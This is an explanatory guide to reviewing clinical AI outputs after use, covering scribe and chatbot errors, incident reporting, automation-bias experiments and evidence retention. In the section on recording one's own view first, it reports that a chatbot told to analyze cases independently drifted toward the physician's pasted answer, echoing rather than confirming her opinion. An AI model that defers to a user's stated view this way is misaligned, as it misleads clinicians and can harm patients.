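# Reviewing clinical AI outputs after use: judging whether trust was warranted and reporting failures

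## What reviewing a clinical AI output after use involves

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) software to read scans, warn staff that a patient may be getting worse, draft medical notes and answer clinical questions. An output is anything such a tool shows or writes, such as a flag, score, draft note, summary or recommendation. Clinicians (doctors, nurses and other professionals who treat patients) decide on the spot what to do with it. Post-use review means looking back at one patient's care or a sample of cases to judge whether relying on the output was justified.

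Reliance means acting on an output, or not acting because the tool raised no concern. A tool can therefore affect care as much when it issues no alert as when it issues one. Trust is the belief that leads a clinician to rely on the tool. An AI-assisted episode is a period of one patient's care in which a clinician saw an AI output or could have seen one.

Hospitals already have most of the processes they need to review AI outputs after use, because they were investigating mistakes long before they bought AI. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission (the main US hospital accreditor) and the Coalition for Health AI (an industry coalition), recommends using existing safety structures rather than creating new ones where possible. ECRI, a US patient safety nonprofit, ranked AI in diagnosis first among its ten safety concerns for 2026 and poor recognition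 and reporting of harm fifth, according to ACDIS's *ECRI's top 10 patient safety concerns in 2026 published*. The ranking reflects ECRI's judgment about risks rather than a count of injuries.

### Four kinds of tool and their errors

An image reader analyzes a scan or X-ray and marks what may be abnormal. On a screening mammogram, the software may outline a patch of breast tissue as possible cancer. If the tissue is healthy, the mark is a false positive, and the woman may come back for unnecessary tests. If the software misses a cancer, that is a false negative. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, a government agency, warns in its *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) on medical images that rare conditions can be hard for these tools because developers have few examples to train and test them on. Developers also train each tool for particular patients, body parts and scanning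 equipment, so a hospital that uses it on others can expect errors that the published figures do not reflect.

A risk alert uses entries from the patient's electronic record, such as pulse, temperature and blood results, to notify staff of possible danger. One common target is sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The Australian Commission's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) points out that an alert may not take account of the patient's particular circumstances. For example, a sepsis alert may appear for a man whose pulse is fast only because he is in pain after surgery, which is a false positive. In a false negative, an alert that should appear does not, and staff who were not expecting one have no reason to notice. False negatives may also be more common in some groups of patients. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, cite earlier analyses in which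 models trained on skewed historical data could underestimate risk in non-white patients, who then got fewer alerts and later attention.

An ambient scribe is software that drafts a clinical note from the audio of a consultation. The draft is a summary, so the software has to select what to include. Say a woman tells her doctor that she stopped her blood pressure tablets because they made her dizzy. A draft stating that she takes them daily contains an invented statement, known as a hallucination. A draft that leaves out the dizziness contains an omission. The Australian Commission's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) on ambient scribes gives fabricated diagnoses, added or missing treatment steps, and confusion between "medication" and "mediation" as examples of errors. It also warns that the same input can produce different summaries as the underlying models change. Omissions are harder to catch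 than invented statements because they leave nothing in the draft to question, so the doctor has to remember what the patient said.

A chatbot answers typed questions using a large language model, which is software trained on a great deal of text to generate more. A junior doctor might ask one what dose of an antibiotic suits a patient with weak kidneys. The answer could contain a dose that appears in no guideline, or it could give the usual dose but omit the reduction that weak kidneys require. Joyce and colleagues list three hazards of tools built on language models: invented content, answers that vary, and authoritative wording regardless of uncertainty. Because of the third hazard, a confident tone is not evidence that an answer is correct.

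The terms "false positive" and "false negative" suit tools that give yes-or-no answers, but they work poorly for scribes and chatbots because one draft note can contain twenty accurate statements and a dangerous one. A reviewer has to check each statement in a text output and then look for omissions.

### Safety events, incident reports and the quality program

The Joint Commission's *Patient Safety Systems* (2025) defines a patient safety event as an event, incident or condition that harmed a patient or could have. An event that caused harm is an adverse event, and one that posed a risk but did no harm is a near miss, or close call. A wrong dose is a near miss if a pharmacist stops it, or if the patient swallows it and stays well. A hazardous condition is a circumstance, other than the patient's own illness, that makes harm more likely. A sepsis tool that has stopped receiving laboratory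 results would be a hazardous condition even before any patient was harmed.

The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI advise hospitals to treat an AI tool's contribution to harm or a near miss as a patient safety event. Their examples include unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and a major loss of performance after an update. Hospital staff are more used to reporting incidents that happened to one person on one day than a loss of performance, which is a state of the software and may be spread thinly over hundreds of patients.

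An incident report is a written account of a patient safety event that someone files in the hospital's safety reporting system. PSNet's *Reporting Patient Safety Events* (2019), a primer from a US government patient safety site, last reviewed in 2025, describes such systems as passive surveillance. They capture only what people choose to report, unlike a team that searches charts for errors. Most reports come from people involved in the event, such as a nurse or pharmacist present when a medication error occurred. According to the primer, a good system protects the privacy of people who report, takes reports from many kinds of staff, circulates summaries promptly and has a set procedure for reviewing reports and planning action.

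The quality program consists of the people and committees who do that reviewing and the procedures they follow. Its staff define the problem, analyze how it happened, look for a remedy and tell the rest of the hospital what they changed. The Joint Commission wants staff to look for weaknesses in the system before looking for someone to blame, and holds that a hospital should never punish anyone for reporting. It does not rule out discipline for reckless conduct.

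Most events never reach the program. ECRI's *Event Reporting* cites an older study by the federal health department's inspector general in which hospital staff did not report 86% of events, partly because they misunderstood what counted as harm. Physicians report the least, and according to PSNet they generally do not use voluntary reporting systems. This is a problem for clinical AI because physicians often read the scan the AI marked or sign the note it drafted, so they are best placed to see the mistake.

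### What the Australian guide asks of clinicians afterwards

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care released its guide on August 12, 2025, as part of a set of documents for doctors, nurses, imaging staff and allied health professionals. The set applies to general practice, private practice and community health as well as hospitals, according to its announcement, *Pragmatic AI guidance for clinicians*. The guide divides its advice into what to do before, during and after use. It is not a statute, though parts of it restate legal obligations.

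The first duty after use is monitoring. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care wants clinicians to make sure someone continually checks AI outputs for accuracy and relevance, and to hold records made with AI to the same standard as records made by hand. In its AI scribe scenario, the Commission suggests that clinicians start by noting what the drafts get right and wrong, then bring those notes to meetings where colleagues discuss the tool.

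The guide also tells clinicians to label records that AI helped to create. Without a label, a reviewer who opens a note months later, perhaps at a different hospital, cannot tell whether the doctor or the AI scribe wrote a doubtful sentence.

The wording on harm is stronger. Clinicians are to escalate any risk, near miss or actual harm immediately within their organization, and to contact the patient to work out what would reduce the danger. Some cases must also go to regulators. Because a risk alone triggers the duty to escalate, a strict reading would require a doctor to escalate an invented diagnosis found in a draft, even if they deleted it before signing.

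The Australian Commission warns that users may not notice when a tool has been updated, and that changed outputs can affect other systems that use them. A tool's purpose can also shift, which the guide calls "creep." Its example is a scribe that begins adding recommended tests or treatments to consultation summaries. Under Australian rules, that scribe has become a medical device subject to regulation, and the evidence that supported it as a note-taker may no longer apply, though the clinician may not have been told about any of these changes.

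Last, clinicians should report what they observe to governance forums and, where appropriate, to the developer. The forum can be an existing incident committee or, in a small practice, the management meeting.

The forums matter more than their place at the end of the list suggests, because a doctor who sees only her own patients and drafts can correct an error but cannot work out how often the tool makes it. The guide also sets no sample size or interval for checking. Continuous monitoring is a task for an organization, and the companion guidance for organizations was still at the proposal stage in May 2026, when the Commission's staff presented *Governance and Safety in AI and Digital Innovation* (2026).

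### Why ordinary review can miss an AI failure

Ordinary review starts when someone notices that something went wrong and can say roughly what. AI failures interfere with both steps.

The clinician may not know that AI was involved. Joyce and colleagues found, in discussions with health systems, developers and regulators, that staff vary in how aware they are of the AI in the clinical software they use, and that this can lead them to blame an event on something else or not report it. Patients and families often detect harm early, but they rarely see these tools, so a complaint about a delayed diagnosis will not mention the software that ranked the scan as low priority. Purchasing checks can also miss the AI. The Victorian Department of Health's *Ambient AI scribes advisory* (2026) points out that scribe features can arrive in an update to a product the hospital already owns, without the scrutiny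 of a formal purchase.

The same fault can also repeat across many patients. In a hypothetical example, an AI scribe tends to drop the word "no" from "no chest pain," and forty doctors each notice it once in a month. Each corrects the note and assumes it was a one-off slip, so the hospital has forty near misses but no reports, and nobody sees the pattern. The same can happen with any widely used tool. Where the errors fall on one group of patients, as with the sepsis models above, reviewers need to compare groups, because they have almost no chance of seeing the cause in a single case.

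A developer's update can change how an image-reading AI interprets the same scan, so a reviewer who runs an old image through the current version may be testing a different tool from the one the radiologist used. Unless the hospital kept the original output and the version number, the reviewer may never learn what the tool showed the radiologist.

The hardest failure to find is a wrong output that everyone accepted. When a radiologist rejects a mark on a scan, the record shows a disagreement that a reviewer can examine. But if the software and the radiologist both miss a small lung tumor, the software result and the report agree, and the file looks like a healthy patient's. The error is found only if a later scan or a second reader reveals it. Automation bias, the tendency to favor a machine's output over one's own judgment, makes such agreement more likely. So a hospital that reviews only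 the cases in which staff overrode a tool will find many of the tool's false alarms but few of the errors that staff accepted.

### Three questions to keep apart

Reviewing an AI-assisted episode involves three questions that can have different answers in the same case, but people tend to combine them by asking whether "the AI worked."

The reviewer checks whether the output was right by comparing it with the best available evidence, such as a biopsy result or a recording of the consultation.

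A clinician's trust in an AI output was warranted if what she knew or could have checked at the time justified it, whatever the outcome. The reviewer judges this from what the clinician could see on the screen and in the chart, what she knew of the tool's record on similar patients, and how much time she had.

The reviewer judges whether the output changed the patient's care by comparing what happened with what would probably have happened without the tool. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the judgment is always partly a guess.

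The junior doctor with the antibiotic question gets the correct reduced dose from the chatbot and prescribes it without opening the hospital's drug reference, which is one click away. The patient recovers, but the doctor's trust was unwarranted because he had no reason to believe that particular answer and could easily have checked it. A review that starts from bad outcomes will miss this case, and he may do the same next week with a wrong answer.

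In another version of the missed lung tumor example, the radiologist read the image carefully before looking at the software's result, the tumor was hidden behind the heart, and the tool had a good local record on images of that kind. Her trust in the output was warranted even though it was wrong. The error probably made no difference to the patient either, since the radiologist had already found nothing.

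In a third case, an AI scribe adds a penicillin allergy that the patient never mentioned, and the doctor signs the note without reading it. A pharmacist asks the patient about the allergy before anyone changes a prescription, and corrects the record. The output was wrong and the doctor's trust in it was unwarranted, but the treatment stayed the same, so this is a near miss and should be reported as one.

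The tumor case also counts as a patient safety event because the definition depends on harm or possible harm, not on anyone's judgment. A reviewer who concludes that the radiologist acted reasonably still has to report it.

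## How clinicians decide whether to rely on an output

Clinicians usually base their trust in an output on the tool's intended use, evidence from similar patients, the tool's performance at their own hospital, the confidence it displays, how well the output fits the patient, and their past experience with the tool. All six are legitimate reasons to rely on an output, but each has a weakness.

### Intended use and evidence from similar patients

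A tool's intended use is the task and patient group for which its developer offers it. For a regulated medical device, this appears in the instructions for use, which the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care tells clinicians to read before they start. The Commission adds that generic, publicly available AI tools may not have been designed for health care. The junior doctor who asked a chatbot about an antibiotic dose may have had no statement of intended use to consult.

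A tool's stated purpose can mislead clinicians when the software measures something slightly different. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an algorithm that used health spending as a stand-in for medical need, so staff could mistake its measure of cost for a measure of illness. The algorithm systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were.

Evidence from similar patients usually means a published study of the tool's accuracy. The Commission suggests that clinicians ask the developer about the training data and check that the tool suits the local population. Deciding which patients count as similar is difficult because two groups can match on age and diagnosis but differ in how ill they are, what other conditions they have or which scanner took the image. A tool can also be accurate on average but work badly for a particular group.

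Evidence of this kind is scarce for language models. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 review that identified 4,609 peer-reviewed studies of language models in medicine. Only 1,048 used real patient data, and 19 of those were prospective randomized trials. So a doctor who has read that a chatbot does well on difficult cases has probably read about invented or published cases rather than patients like hers.

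### Local performance and the value of a positive result

Developers often publish a tool's sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears. But clinicians at the bedside need the positive predictive value, which is the share of the tool's positive results that are true positives in the population where the hospital uses it. That share depends on how common the disease is, so no developer can state one value that holds everywhere.

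In an invented example, a hospital runs a tool on 1,000 patients, of whom 20 have the disease. Sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Negative result | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The tool flags 18 of the 20 patients who have the disease and 98 (10%) of the 980 who do not. A positive result is therefore correct in 18 of 116 cases, a positive predictive value of 15.5%. A negative result is correct in 882 of 884 cases, or 99.8%.

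A doctor who thinks of this tool as "90% accurate" and trusts positive and negative results equally will believe positive results, which are wrong more than five times in six, and may order needless tests after negative results, which are almost always right. A positive result still raises the patient's chance of having the disease from 2% to 15.5%, which is a good reason to order a confirming test but not to start a risky treatment.

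The 99.8% also makes the tool look more useful than it is. Calling all 1,000 patients disease-free would be right for 980 of them, or 98%. A negative result from the tool lowers the risk of disease from 20 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000, but nothing on the screen distinguishes the two missed patients from the 882 whose negative results are correct.

Suppose a specialist clinic uses the same tool on 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have the disease. It produces 180 true positives and 80 false positives, so its positive predictive value is 69%. A negative result is right 97.3% of the time. Clinicians can therefore trust a positive result much more in this setting, and a negative result somewhat less.

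Local figures avoid this problem, but they go out of date. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a model used nationwide by the US Veterans Health Administration. Its positive predictive value fell over time while its false positives increased. A clinician who relies on a figure from the tool's launch may be trusting it for performance it no longer delivers.

### Stated confidence and fit with the patient

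Many tools display a score, and a clinician is likely to take 80 out of 100 to mean that the output is right eight times in ten. That holds only if someone has compared the scores with what patients turned out to have. In an experiment on patients with severe breathing trouble, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues adjusted their model's scores for how common each disease was (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 2025). A score of 50 consistently marked the line between a negative and a positive result for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease only after this adjustment.

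Chatbots often convey confidence through their prose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, called it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

Of the grounds for relying on an output, fit with the patient is the one clinicians can judge best. The Australian Commission notes that a patient's other illnesses may not match the data behind the tool, and advises clinicians to investigate further when an output contradicts their intuition. Arithmetic supports this advice. A doctor using the tool from the example might put a patient's chance of disease at 30%, based on symptoms, before she sees the output. Of 1,000 such patients, 300 would have the disease and 700 would not. The tool would miss 30 of the 300 and correctly clear 630 of the 700, so a negative result would still leave a risk of 30 in 660, or 4.5%.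 That is about twenty times the risk after a negative result in the original group, even if the tool's sensitivity and specificity hold for patients like this one.

Judging an output by whether it fits the clinician's own impression prompts a check only when the two disagree. If the clinician and the tool make the same mistake, the output seems to fit. A clinician can also dismiss a correct output because it does not match a mistaken first impression.

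### Past experience with the tool

Clinicians learn whether to trust a tool by using it, much as they learn whether to trust people by working with them. The experiments on this are discouraging. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the figures show how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how any real product performs.

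Even prompt feedback may not correct a mistaken belief. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to decide whether to give a drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered whatever the label. The physicians saw each outcome immediately, but they still gave the drug to 89% of the high-sensitivity group and 56% of the low-sensitivity group. Afterwards, the 105 physicians in the analysis rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the high-sensitivity group and 51 for the low-sensitivity group. The right answer was 50 for both.

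This probably happened because the labels influenced whom the physicians treated, and therefore what evidence they saw. A physician who treats more patients in one group also sees more recoveries there, which seem to confirm the label. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians did not notice. They lacked the patient histories they would have in a real clinic, but feedback there is also slower and often never arrives.

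Experience can also make people trust a tool too little. With a positive predictive value of 15.5%, staff see more than five false alarms for every true one, and Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that clinicians accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat. A nurse who concludes from fifty false alarms that the tool is usually wrong is correct, but that knowledge will not help her recognize a true alert.

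A clinician's experience with a tool, such as a radiologist's year of good results, may also have been with an earlier version of the software. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of FDA-approved radiology AI devices in which 44.9% had gone through version updates.

### What clinicians say earns their trust

*Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* reports interviews with clinicians who use AI to help detect melanoma, a skin cancer. Some highly experienced clinicians said they turned to the tool for a second opinion in the few cases where their own judgment left them unsure. They compared it to different kinds of colleagues. Some valued it for the large number of images it drew on, while others gave its opinion less weight.

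People who consult a tool only when in doubt are consulting it when they are easiest to sway. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, an experiment outside medicine, compared advice that appeared automatically with advice that participants had to request. Participants were more likely to follow advice they had requested, whether it was right or wrong.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, covered 57 studies. Eleven reported that clinicians' trust matched the tool's competence. Influences on this match included relevant explanations, signals of confidence, agreement with clinical reasoning and feedback on the system's performance. In three of the 11, however, researchers also saw signs of over-reliance or related biases, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. The features that clinicians find trustworthy can therefore also make them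 less careful.

Broader surveys of opinion help less with this question. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Huotari, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) combined 26 qualitative studies and found that professionals hoped for efficiency but worried about jobs, communication, technical problems and ethics. These are views about AI in general, and a nurse may hold any of them while accepting or rejecting a particular alert.

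What clinicians say about their trust may not match what they do. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study rated the reliability of the AI labels at 3.65 out of 5 on average, although the labels carried no information. Neither that rating nor a physician's general attitude toward AI had a significant effect on how often the physician gave the drug. If a hospital surveys its staff and finds healthy skepticism, it still knows little about whether they reject wrong outputs.

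### Experiments with wrong advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known trial, an online survey run from April 2022 to January 2023. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant reviewed nine short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in each case.

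Two vignettes had no AI predictions and set a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. Six included AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The ninth included the opinion of a hypothetical colleague, according to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital physicians. The researchers randomly assigned 231 participants to see predictions alone and 226 to see predictions with image explanations, which showed which part of the chest X-ray the model used.

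| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard predictions with explanations | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased predictions with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss from biased predictions, but the confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the trial provided no good evidence that they helped. The Hospitalist reported that most of the loss without explanations came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases that patients did not have.

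The harm from a biased prediction was about four times the benefit of a standard one, so a hospital would lose the whole benefit if roughly one case in five got a biased prediction. This estimate is rough and based on artificial cases, but it explains why studies of similar tools can reach opposite conclusions. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and medical students diagnosed ear conditions from images, and their accuracy rose from 64% to 75% with suggestions from a fictitious AI. The suggestions were right for 18 of the 21 images, and a lower share of correct suggestions might have erased the gain.

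More recent trials have tested language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers in Pakistan randomized 44 physicians between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got unaltered advice, and the others got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes.

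The physicians with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. They also listed the correct diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases where they occurred, the drop in those cases was about twice as large. Use of the chatbot was optional, but about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

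Jabbour and colleagues found a loss of similar size in a 2025 experiment in which 259 clinicians from nine states chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. For conditions the AI generally got wrong, treatment accuracy was 62% without AI and 50% when clinicians saw its predictions. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-rays, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points when the AI was wrong, and by 9.6 points among students.

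A smaller trial suggests that counting every match with a wrong AI suggestion as over-reliance overstates the problem. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the physicians' own first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of assisted consultations. The researchers also ran the AI during the unassisted consultations without showing its output, and the physicians still reached the same wrong answer 38.8% of the time.

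The gap between those two figures could be due to chance, and the paper lists the tool's manufacturer among its affiliations. Even so, the hidden comparison matters because the over-reliance rate, the share of wrong outputs that clinicians accepted, includes mistakes they would have made anyway. All of these experiments used vignettes or simulations, often with far more errors than a working tool should produce, so over-reliance rates in practice need to be measured separately.

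### Explanations

After the 2023 trial, Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had deliberately made the faulty explanations obvious, with the model focusing on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives low bone density in patients over 80 as an example. The team expected participants to notice and disregard the prediction, but they did not.

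Another test also found little benefit from visual explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a visual explanation. The last increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

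Written reasoning has done better, though not in every format. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomized 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without help or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a plain answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a step-by-step account of the reasoning. The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the unaided group. The plain answer and the ranked list did not significantly improve accuracy.

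When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw a ranked list of diagnoses gave the top one 80% of the time. The figure was about 30% with the plain answer or the step-by-step account. The result for the list is surprising because doctors learn to think in such lists, and the format appears to invite doubt.

Some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may have come from better answers. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its steps and in 75% when it gave a plain answer. The advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this difference statistically, but it was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format. On this evidence, a hospital could reasonably ask a vendor for visible reasoning, but should not count on that reasoning to expose errors.

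### Recording one's own view first

If a clinician writes down her diagnosis before she sees the output, the output cannot influence it. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional diagnosis first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Recording a diagnosis first seems to have made them attached to it. This step may lower the over-reliance rate but raise the under-reliance rate, the share of correct outputs that clinicians reject.

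*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomized 70 US physicians to consult a customized GPT-4 either from the start or after giving their own answers. Average scores were 85% and 82% respectively, a difference that could be chance, while physicians with conventional resources scored 75%. The group that used AI from the start scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. This does not settle whether physicians should answer before consulting AI, because the AI alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it, so there was little bad advice for an independent first answer to protect them from.

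In the trial's second group, however, the chatbot was instructed to analyze each case independently before considering the answer the physician had pasted in. The transcripts suggest that it did not, and that its analysis drifted toward the physician's answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examined this effect across eight models and found that a clinician's reasoning can make the AI's later advice better or worse. If a doctor tells a chatbot what she suspects and it agrees, it may be repeating her opinion rather than confirming it. She should record her view where the tool cannot read it, which also gives a later reviewer evidence of what she thought before she saw the output.

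### Displayed uncertainty, withheld outputs and training

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning display on 72 physicians with AI training. All the physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six vignettes, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a rating averaged from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw this display scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

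This is the most encouraging result among the remedies, but it comes from a preprint, and the trial cannot separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The method also depends on the other models catching the error. If they all make the same mistake, the doctor sees a green light on a wrong answer.

A tool could instead withhold outputs that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in the 2025 experiment by showing 134 of the clinicians the message "the model defers to you" in place of doubtful predictions. This recovered part of the lost accuracy. But the clinicians left more patients who needed treatment untreated than they did without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though each had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this.

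That result came under favorable conditions, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. A real tool can only estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it will sometimes show wrong ones and withhold correct ones. Undertreatment may also be the more dangerous mistake in acute respiratory failure.

The physicians in Pakistan still followed flawed advice after 20 hours of training. This amount of training was therefore not enough, but their trial had no untrained group, so whether it helped at all is unknown. Clinical experience offers partial protection, as the mammogram readers showed. Medical schools have begun to try their own exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on AI's limitations and then used a web application with a built-in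 chatbot, but notes that evaluation of automation bias at this stage of training remains limited.

### Who should judge

The Australian Commission holds each clinician accountable for every AI output that informs a decision, a finding or a record. Clinicians must confirm the evidence for the tool, understand its risks and review its outputs. They should also be ready to tell patients that they remain responsible for the final decision. The case for this view is strong because only the clinician has examined the patient, and she can stop a wrong output before it does harm. If a rule let her pass responsibility to software or a committee, she would have less reason to check the output.

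The opposing view is that individuals cannot do what the rule asks. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an argument from work on human oversight that a clinician's presence is not enough unless the clinician has the knowledge, mental space and authority to intervene. They hold the developer and the deploying organization responsible for a tool's local performance, and clinical leaders and those who manage the workflow responsible for unsafe reliance.

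One doctor can learn little from her own use of a tool. If she uses the tool from the 1,000-patient example on 100 patients a year, she will see about two who have the disease. She can expect it to miss one case every five years, and she will have no sign when it happens. Checking outputs also takes time, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to software more as its outputs become harder to verify.

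The experiments support the institutional side. Even with training, explanations and the freedom to ignore the advice, clinicians followed wrong outputs often enough to do worse than colleagues who never saw them. The guide's instruction to evaluate outputs critically doesn't explain how to do so.

A committee that approves a clinical AI tool can establish that the tool works well on average at its hospital, but it cannot know whether a particular patient has a rare condition. Staff may also read the committee's approval as a reason to stop checking the tool's outputs. Sebin and Karaman Sebin concede that there is little evidence so far that governance processes reduce harm to patients.

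Responsibility is sensibly divided according to who can obtain the information. The institution should vouch for the tool's intended use, evidence and local performance, and give clinicians its positive and negative predictive values in a form they can use at the bedside. It should also check whether a displayed confidence score means what it appears to mean. The clinician should be responsible for whether the output fits the patient and for checks that were within reach, such as opening the drug reference or reading the note before signing it. A reviewer who knows how the case ended will find those checks more obvious than they were at the time.

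The Commission's guide already partly supports this view. It tells clinicians to use only tools that their organization has authorized or supplied, and to raise doubts about the evidence with the organization. It also acknowledges that smaller organizations may have to set up their own governance. In a practice with one doctor, that doctor is also the institution, and she has too few patients to measure a tool's performance and no committee to do it for her.

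## Reviewing one AI-assisted episode of care

The reviewer saves the evidence before anyone deletes it, establishes what was true, and then judges the output, the clinician's reliance on it and the effect on the patient, in that order. Finally, the reviewer decides whether to close the case, discuss it with colleagues or report it.

### Choosing the case

Most reviews start with a sign of trouble, such as a complaint, an injury or a later scan that contradicts an earlier report. A hospital should also review some episodes in which nothing seemed to go wrong, to look for errors that no one noticed.

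The reviewer then writes down which output and which decision the review covers. For example, the review might ask whether the radiologist had good reason to rely on the tool's negative result when she signed her report at 2:26 a.m. Asking only whether the AI missed the bleed would leave out the clinician. If the tool displayed nothing, the reviewer treats the absence of a flag as the output.

### Saving the evidence

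The reviewer should save the evidence on the first day, before interviewing anyone.

| What to save | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The output as the clinician saw it, ideally as a screenshot | Running the tool again may give a different result, and the tool's files may contain scores that never appeared on the screen |
| The tool's version | An update can change the output for the same patient |
| The inputs, such as the scan, blood results or audio | An alert may have failed because a blood result never reached the tool |
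| The threshold, which is the score at which the tool raises a flag | The hospital may have chosen it, so the remedy may be a new setting rather than new software |
| The times when the output appeared and the clinician acted | An output that appeared after the decision cannot have influenced it |
| The clinician's actions, such as opening, editing or dismissing the output | They show what the clinician did, though not why |

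The reviewer should also ask the clinician for a short written account of what she thought before and after she saw the output. Memory changes as people learn how a case ended, so an account written the same day is much more useful than one written the following month.

An ambient scribe produces a series of records: the audio, a transcript, a draft note and the note the clinician signs. Comparing each with the next shows where an error began. If the audio and transcript differ, the error arose in transcription. If the transcript is correct but the draft is wrong, the error arose when the software wrote the note. A difference between the draft and the signed note is the clinician's edit.

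### Why the evidence disappears

Often only the signed note remains in the patient's record. The vendor holds the scribe's audio, interim transcript, draft and data about the visit, according to Physicians Practice (2026), a trade publication.

Many hospitals don't keep these records for long. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a patient group's summary of an essay in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports that most US institutions, and perhaps all, delete transcripts once the note is final, and that many never receive the audio. The estimate comes from conversations among colleagues and discussions in professional networks, because institutions have generally not shared their policies. UCSF Health, a California health system, does tell patients that it permanently deletes recordings within 30 days.

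AI scribe vendors keep different records for different lengths of time, which affects what a reviewer can check. Athelas lets each site choose how long to keep audio and transcripts, with a minimum of one day, and then deletes them automatically overnight, according to its *Scribe Retention Policy*. Aura deletes notes and transcripts, including backups, after 21 days on its free plan and after 30, 60 or 90 days on paid plans, as Soni explains in *Data Retention in Aura AI Scribe*. Twofold never stores audio, but keeps transcripts, generated notes and clinicians' edits until the user deletes them. A reviewer could therefore see what a doctor changed in a Twofold draft, but could not check whether the software misheard the patient.

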